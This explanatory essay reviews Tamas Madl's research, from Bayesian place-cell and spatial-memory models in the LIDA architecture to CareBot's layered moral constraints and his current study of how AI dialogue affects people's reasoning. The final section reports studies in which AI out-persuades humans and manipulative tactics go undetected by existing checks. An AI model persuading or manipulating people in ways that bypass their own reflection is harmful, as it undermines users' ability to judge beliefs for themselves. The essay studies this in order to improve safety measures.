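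Applying Bayes' rule means multiplying probabilities, and in the 2014 paper Madl and his co-authors suggest how a neuron might do that. A cell that fires only when its inputs arrive almost simultaneously is most active where all of them are active, which approximates multiplication. They calculated from published measurements that the time window for place cells is about 7 ms. They then simulated one grid cell, one border cell and one place cell. The place cell's field formed between the fields of the other two, closer to the narrower, more precise one. So a neuron could work this way, but they had no recordings showing that real place cells do.

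A good fit to field sizes doesn't settle the matter either, because other mechanisms would produce the same pattern. In the boundary vector cell model, the main rival that Madl and colleagues discuss, each input cell responds to a boundary at a certain distance and in a certain direction. These cells respond less selectively to more distant boundaries, and the place cell adds up their signals. This model uses no Bayesian weighting, yet it fits the box recordings better than Madl's does and also accounts for what happens to place fields when an experimenter inserts a barrier. But it needs up to seven parameters per place cell, or more than 700 for the circular track, where the basic Bayesian model needs one.

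I would expect cue reliability to separate the two accounts better than field size.

If an experimenter made one landmark harder to see, a Bayesian place cell's field should shift by a predictable amount towards the position that the other cues indicate. None of the three data sets included such a manipulation.

There is better evidence that behaviour is approximately Bayesian. Nardini's group asked people to return an object to its original place using landmarks, their sense of their own movement, or both. Adults' responses varied less when they used both, and the reduction was nearly as large as optimal weighting would allow. But trial-and-error learning can also lead to near-optimal weighting in some tasks, without any neuron representing a probability.

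The 2014 paper does not claim that place cells implement any statistical equation. *A computational cognitive framework of spatial memory in brains and robots* (Madl, Franklin and colleagues, 2018) goes further and calls the earlier results the first neural-level evidence for Bayesian inference in these brain areas. It also concedes that there is little experimental support for any proposal about how neurons represent uncertainty, and this concession is closer to what the rat data show than the stronger claim is.

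A more recent account, *A Neural Model of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hippocampal Theta Rhythms*, describes a self-organising network in which place cells emerge through learning. Madl's model takes the inputs and their connections as given, so both accounts could be right.

### How people group the buildings they know

Besides knowing their own position, people remember where hundreds of other things are. Earlier experiments suggested that they divide this spatial memory into sub-maps. In *Exploring the Structure of Spatial Representations* (2016), Madl, Franklin and colleagues tried to predict which buildings a particular person would group together.

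To find the groups, they had people list the same few buildings from memory several times, usually from a given starting building. Buildings that appeared together in every list, in whatever order, counted as a sub-map. Someone who always lists the bakery next to the café and the library next to the museum has two sub-maps. A single lapse of attention can break up a group, so they left out the 8.5–10% of lists that would have significantly changed the result.

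The first experiment tested whether these groups affect anything besides the lists people make. The 152 participants, recruited online, each chose five buildings in a city they knew well. Of these, 86 drew sketch maps that were better than chance, and 53 of the 86 had groups in their lists. Pairs of buildings in the same sub-map were about as far apart as pairs in different sub-maps, roughly 1,240 m on average, but people estimated 676 m for pairs in the same sub-map and 1,139 m for pairs in different ones. They also took longer to estimate walking times between sub-maps than within one.

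Distance best predicted whether two buildings shared a sub-map, but similarity in appearance or function also mattered. The importance of each feature varied more between people than between one person's maps, so Madl and colleagues trained a separate model for each participant. The model learned from some of the person's maps how likely two buildings were to belong together, given their differences, and treated unlikely pairs as far apart. A clustering algorithm then grouped the buildings on the person's other maps and determined the number of groups.

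| Test | People analysed | Maps predicted without any error | Pairs of buildings classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality, 5 buildings | 12 of 50 | 75.0% | 83% |
| Real cities, 5 buildings | 54 of 81 | 68.6% | 87% |
| Real cities, 8 buildings | 19 of 30 | 79.2% | 95% |

Random guessing would get about 3% of the maps right at best, but straight-line distance alone gets about 40% in the real cities. That is the fairer comparison, and the personal models still beat it by a wide margin. One common model for everybody predicted 60.2% of the five-building maps and 41.7% of the eight-building maps. (The paper's text and table disagree about which figure belongs to which condition. The assignment here follows the number of maps, since 41.7% is exactly 20 out of 48.)

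The exclusions limit how far these results generalise. In virtual reality, 38 of the 50 students were excluded because they drew too few maps that were better than chance, so the 75% describes a minority with unusually good spatial memory for the task. The estimate of measurement noise is also doubtful. Simulated lapses of attention suggested that even a perfect model could predict only about 63% of the five-building maps and 78% of the eight-building ones, but the actual model exceeded both limits.

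### Building maps in LIDA

Madl and his colleagues added these ideas to LIDA in stages. *Spatial Working Memory in the LIDA Cognitive Architecture* (2013) added route planning. Locations are nodes in a hierarchical grid. Activation spreads from the goals through neighbouring nodes, and the agent follows it back to the goals. *Towards real-world capable spatial memory in the LIDA cognitive architecture* (Madl, Franklin and colleagues, 2016) combined route planning with the place-cell model, the clustering of maps and a new method for correcting maps.

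In the combined system, a neural network recognises objects in the robot's camera images and activates their nodes in PAM. Structure-building codelets attach these objects to place nodes in the workspace and link the place nodes into a map. Place nodes that become part of a conscious broadcast can enter long-term memory and trigger route-following behaviour.

The agent represents its own position as a collection of guesses, and updates them in a repeating sequence:

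1. It moves every guess by its estimated movement, with some random variation.
2. It discards guesses that conflict with the landmarks it observes.
3. It takes the average of the remaining guesses as its position and their spread as its uncertainty, and starts the next round from them.

Unlike a single bell curve, a collection of guesses can represent two quite different possibilities, such as being at either of two similar crossroads.

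Some error remains, and it becomes obvious when the agent returns to a place it knows. Suppose a robot walks around a block and recognises the building where it started, but its map puts the two sightings 10 m apart. Roboticists call this the loop-closing problem. LIDA spreads the correction along the path. In the simplest case, the latest position moves by the full 10 m, the halfway point by 5 m and the starting point not at all. Nearby landmarks move with the path.

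Madl and colleagues suggest that the brain does something similar during hippocampal replay, when place cells fire again in the order of a recent journey or in reverse. The idea is plausible because replay occurs at the end of a run, when such a correction would be useful, but this doesn't show that replay corrects maps. The method also adjusts only positions, not headings, although a small heading error can become a large position error over a long walk.

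### What the robot did

According to OFAI, the original plan was to put the system on a physical PR2 humanoid robot. The published robot results instead come from a simulated Atlas, a Boston Dynamics humanoid, in a simulator with realistic physics and graphics. In one demonstration, the robot explored an environment based on the layout of a participant's home town, following roads and recognising key landmarks as it built its map. This allowed a comparison between the robot's spatial memory and a person's. The simulator has the same interface as a real robot, so the same code should be able to control one, but the simulation can't replace a test on a real street.

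Madl and colleagues judge the system by how well it explains human behaviour, and accept that standard robotics algorithms locate a robot much more accurately. That is a reasonable aim for a model of the mind, but it makes success harder to interpret. A robot's average error depends partly on how much noise its designers assume, so an average error similar to a person's would be weak evidence that the two use the same method. Looking for distortions that depend on sub-maps, like those in the distance estimates, would be a more specific test.

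The closest competitor they discuss is RatSLAM, a robot navigation system partly inspired by the rat hippocampus. It had already mapped outdoor environments and closed large loops, but it stores its map in a network of fixed size and had only planned routes along paths it already knew. LIDA's map can grow, and its planning method is meant to allow new shortcuts, but RatSLAM had the stronger record outside simulation.

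## How would a LIDA robot make moral decisions, and what does Madl study in AI safety now?

A robot that can find its way around a home can also harm the people who live there. In *Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture* (2015), Madl and Franklin outlined how a care robot controlled by LIDA might avoid this. They asked what a robot with a few known tasks would need in order to do those tasks safely. They did not try to give it a complete ethical theory, because philosophers disagree about which one is right and most are too vague to program.

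Their example is Care-O-bot, a home assistant with an arm, walking supports, two cameras and a laser scanner. It had fetched and carried objects in demonstrations. In principle it could also help someone stand up, monitor vital signs and phone for help.

### What the proposal took from earlier work

The idea of using LIDA for moral decisions came from Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*. They argued that an agent can make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for any other decision. They counted quick, habitual responses that express values as moral decisions too. They expected moral machines to eventually need both top-down approaches, which start from rules or an ethical theory, and bottom-up approaches, in which values come from feelings, habits or learning. They wanted a LIDA agent to consider as much ethically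 relevant information as it could in the time available, even if it then followed no single ethical theory perfectly.

The development method came from the philosopher Thomas Powers. In *Adaptation of Programmed Constraints* (2011), he proposed that programmers adapt a computer's constraints step by step as it gains new abilities that matter morally. They can then make progress with limited knowledge of both ethics and engineering, and without first settling whether computers are intelligent or autonomous.

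### Four levels of constraint

The more a robot can do, the harder it is to make sure it acts well. Madl and Franklin therefore restrict its actions at four levels, three of which come from the philosopher Aaron Sloman. They tested part of the design in a simulated robot called CareBot.

| Level | What limits the robot | In CareBot |
|---|---|---|
| Noncognitive | Its body, through low force, low speed or a short reach | Limited speed, light objects only |
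| Reactive | Its set of possible actions, and feelings that inhibit harmful ones | Perception and actions designed for care tasks |
| Deliberative | Explicit rules, and simulations of what each option would cause | Not built |
| Metacognitive | Rules for judging rules | Beyond what LIDA's software supported |

On the reactive level, for example, the command that moves the arm might be limited to small movements, so that no single command produces a full swing. On the metacognitive level, a robot might apply Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. The robot would have to simulate each rule in many scenarios, which Madl and Franklin considered intractable with the computing power and cognitive models of the time.

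The noncognitive level works even when the robot misunderstands the situation. For example, a weak arm can't hit a person hard, even if the robot mistakes the person for a chair.

### Feelings and stored rules

The bottom-up route uses LIDA's feeling nodes. Designers could connect detectors for quick, uncontrolled downward movement and for cries for help to a node for concern. When someone falls, the concern node becomes active enough to enter the conscious broadcast, and the robot chooses to call the emergency services, all within one cognitive cycle. This response comes from connections that the designers chose and weighted, without a rule about falls.

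In the top-down route, designers write rules and store them in declarative memory. LIDA recalls a rule when the current situation resembles the one the rule describes. During volitional decision making, proposers and objectors can also retrieve the rule.

Some rules require the robot to make predictions as well as recognise a situation. To follow utilitarianism, the robot has to choose the action that produces the most happiness overall, so it must predict how everyone affected would feel. LIDA would do this in its "virtual window", a part of the workspace for trying out actions without performing them.

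The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of people. Suppose each person could react in three ways and each reaction could affect the others. An action that affects two people then has 9 possible outcomes, and one that affects ten people has 59,049. The robot would have to repeat the calculation for every option. Madl and Franklin would limit the simulation time and the number of people simulated, and have the robot rely on bottom-up values when a dilemma exceeds those limits. This prevents endless calculation, but it also means the robot would use its simplest mechanism for decisions that affect many people.

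### Writing the moral tests first

In test-driven development, programmers write a test for each feature before the feature itself. Madl and Franklin apply this to moral behaviour. For each of the robot's functions, developers describe simulated situations and define which outcomes are acceptable. For example, if a person falls, the robot may call for help at once, check for injuries and vital signs, and call an ambulance if necessary. After every change, the developers rerun all the tests.

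Suppose the developers add a function that sends the robot to recharge when its battery is low. If the robot now drives to the power outlet when someone falls, the old test fails and the developers know they have to constrain the new function. But the test reveals the conflict only if the simulated battery is low when the person falls, so someone still has to think of that combination.

Madl and Franklin suggest taking tests from legal cases and from UNESCO's casebooks on bioethics. They build on a proposal by the philosopher Peter Asaro, who saw the law as a practical starting point because it already has workable ideas of agency and responsibility. Someone would still have to turn a case about human conduct into a situation for a robot and decide which outcomes are acceptable. People would still disagree about ethics at that point, though about one concrete case at a time.

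The tests could also run while the robot is in use, since LIDA might learn a behaviour that breaks a rule. If any test failed, a mechanism like a dead man's switch would turn the robot off.

### CareBot and the sugary dessert

CareBot works in a simple two-dimensional simulation with patients, a kitchen, a power outlet, food, drinks and medicine. It fetches things for patients and alerts caregivers if a patient's vital signs disappear. In the main example, it has just brought food to one patient when another calls out. The food and the call form two competing coalitions. Normally the food coalition wins, and CareBot hands over the food. If the call is an emergency, a special detector gives the call's coalition much more activation, and CareBot goes to the second patient.

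Madl and Franklin then suppose that the first patient is diabetic and has asked for a very sugary dessert:

1. A detector recognises the high sugar content and activates the concern node.
2. Concern becomes part of the conscious broadcast.
3. CareBot selects a behaviour designed for situations that raise concern, and alerts a caregiver or doctor instead of handing over the dessert.
4. The caregiver explains the danger to the patient or suggests something else to eat.

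The decision is harder if CareBot can't reach anyone. It could respect the patient's autonomy by handing over the dessert, or protect the patient's health by asking them to wait until someone comes. To compare these options, it would have to retrieve what it knows about sugar and diabetes, simulate both outcomes in the virtual window and deliberate over several cycles. Madl and Franklin don't say which option it should choose. Even making the patient wait overrides their wishes for as long as the caregiver is away.

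Only the single-cycle decisions existed in software. CareBot had no stored moral rules and could not deliberate or simulate consequences. Madl and Franklin describe the knowledge CareBot would need for the dessert case, but they did not implement that case. They report no results from any moral test. Even for the example with two patients, which they could have run, they write that the food would "presumably" win.

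### How much protection would this give?

A hand-coded feeling of concern covers only the harms its designers foresaw. A sugar detector would not protect a patient with a nut allergy. It can also fail with diabetes, the illness it was meant for, because a diabetic whose blood sugar has dropped too low needs sugar quickly, and calling a caregiver first would delay treatment.

The tests have a similar weakness, because developers can test only a small fraction of possible situations. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a situation allow more than a million combinations. Whether the robot also behaves well in untested situations depends on what it is responding to. A robot that passes the falling test by detecting fast downward movement may ignore someone who slides slowly from a chair to the floor.

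Switching the robot off can itself cause harm. If Care-O-bot shuts down while helping someone stand up, that person may fall. If it shuts down while monitoring vital signs, an emergency may go unnoticed. A safer design would have a fallback for each task, such as lowering the person into a chair and alerting a caregiver before stopping.

An incrementalist can reply that nobody has a complete list of harms or a complete ethical theory, and that a robot with some constraints is safer than one with none. Developers can start with behaviours whose consequences they understand well. When they discover a problem, such as low blood sugar, they add a detector and a test that later versions of the robot must pass. A narrow set of tasks also limits the number of relevant situations.

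This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete theory first. It is less convincing when the first mistake could be fatal, because people may write the missing test only after someone has died. The method also relies on people noticing a failure and tracing its cause. It therefore suits fetching drinks better than fetching medicine, and CareBot's tasks include both.

### What later surveys found

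In *Toward ethical cognitive architectures for the development of artificial moral agents*, Cervantes, López and Cervantes (2020) found few methods for formally evaluating the ethical rules in such systems. They also expected unforeseen situations to create moral conflicts even for agents with well-defined rules. They suggested using moral emotions, such as anticipated guilt, to handle these conflicts, which supports LIDA's plan to combine rules with feelings. One of the standards projects they list covers fail-safe design for autonomous systems, a problem that a simple off switch does not solve.

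Cervantes and colleagues also use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent because it is carefully designed to pay out the right amount, though it can't tell right from wrong. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information and makes judgements. CareBot as built was closer to the cash machine, and adding the missing rules and deliberation would have moved it towards being an explicit agent.

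In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?*, Hajdas (2025) reviewed nine systems, including CareBot. Three modelled human moral reasoning and six were meant as artificial moral agents. No two used the same cognitive architecture, and none used a shared benchmark. Hajdas found no evaluation method for CareBot beyond the existence of the simulation. Only one of the six artificial agents had a dedicated validation study, in which 64 people judged a conversational robot. Hajdas concluded that cognitive architectures are conditionally suitable for moral reasoning but had so far supported only small experiments.

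One student wrote the thesis over ten weeks and excluded systems that use neural networks, so it describes only a small part of machine ethics. Hajdas is also generous in listing CareBot among the agents that can disobey human commands on moral grounds, because the only such refusal in the chapter is the dessert case, which Madl and Franklin had not built.

### How AI conversations affect people's reasoning

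The CareBot chapter is about harm from a robot's actions, while Madl's current research programme, Human Cognitive Autonomy in AI Interaction, is about how conversations with AI change the way people think. He studies when these conversations support a person's ability to reflect and when they weaken or replace it. He treats this as a separate question from whether any single answer is accurate, harmful or appropriate.

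The question matters more as AI becomes more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for different groups of human persuaders. Coaching elite debaters did not close the gap, but limiting the AI's throughput to human levels did.

Madl uses the text of conversations to measure intellectual humility (recognising the limits of one's knowledge), decentering (stepping back from one's own thoughts) and integrative complexity (seeing several sides of an issue and relating them to each other). For example, someone who writes only that remote work is bad for companies shows little integrative complexity. Adding that remote work makes training harder but recruitment easier distinguishes two sides, and explaining which effect matters more for which kind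 of company relates them.

In a 2026 preprint, Madl reanalysed 1,782 persuasion dialogues between people and AI and found that people's beliefs changed most at medium integrative complexity and less at either end (an inverted U). One possible explanation is that people who see only one side ignore counterarguments, and people who see many sides have already considered them. But the changes that were worrying for safety occurred mainly in dialogues with low complexity. Both findings can be true if beliefs in those dialogues changed less overall but more often in a harmful direction.

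A reanalysis can show whether this pattern exists and whether it holds across groups and topics. It can't show that complexity causes the difference unless the original researchers varied complexity at random. If they randomly assigned people to different AI conversations, the data can show the effects of those conversations, but people who write in a more complex way may also differ in education, interest in the topic or trust in AI. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found that trust in AI somewhat affects the size of the reduction. The causal direction could also be reversed, since someone who is changing their mind may start to write about both sides. Researchers could test the effect of complexity directly by asking a random half of the participants to set out several perspectives before the conversation and then comparing the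 belief changes of the two halves.

Measuring complexity by computer adds further uncertainty. Conway, Conway and Houck warn in *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity* that using automated language measures without fully evaluating their validity is dangerous. A short message might score low because it is short, even if its writer has thought carefully about the issue.

### Receiver-side examinability

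Madl has also written a theoretical paper with the Harvard researcher Sara Lazar, *A receiver-side blind spot in AI safety*, which was under review in 2026. It proposes "receiver-side examinability" as a second dimension of safety, alongside whether the content of an AI's answers complies with the rules. The term presumably refers to how well people can still examine what a conversation is doing to their own thinking. For example, if two chatbots recommend the same sensible pension plan, one might explain the trade-offs while the other flatters the user into agreeing. A check of the recommendation alone would pass both, although only the first chatbot helps the user judge the plan.

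*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) provides some support for looking at the receiver. In 1,035 dialogues between people and AI, existing methods could identify manipulative tactics, but their results did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Language models predicted the change moderately well, with correlations of about 0.3–0.5 (9–25% of the variation). So a check for manipulative language can miss conversations that greatly change people's beliefs.

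But the size of a belief change doesn't measure examinability either. In *Just the Facts*, people who changed their minds mostly credited the AI's facts, evidence and logic. When the reasons are good, a large change may be what a reflective person should make. Madl and Lazar's proposal therefore needs a measure that separates reasoned change from compliance. Researchers could test such a measure by checking whether it predicts how well people can explain and defend their new belief a week later, without the AI's help.
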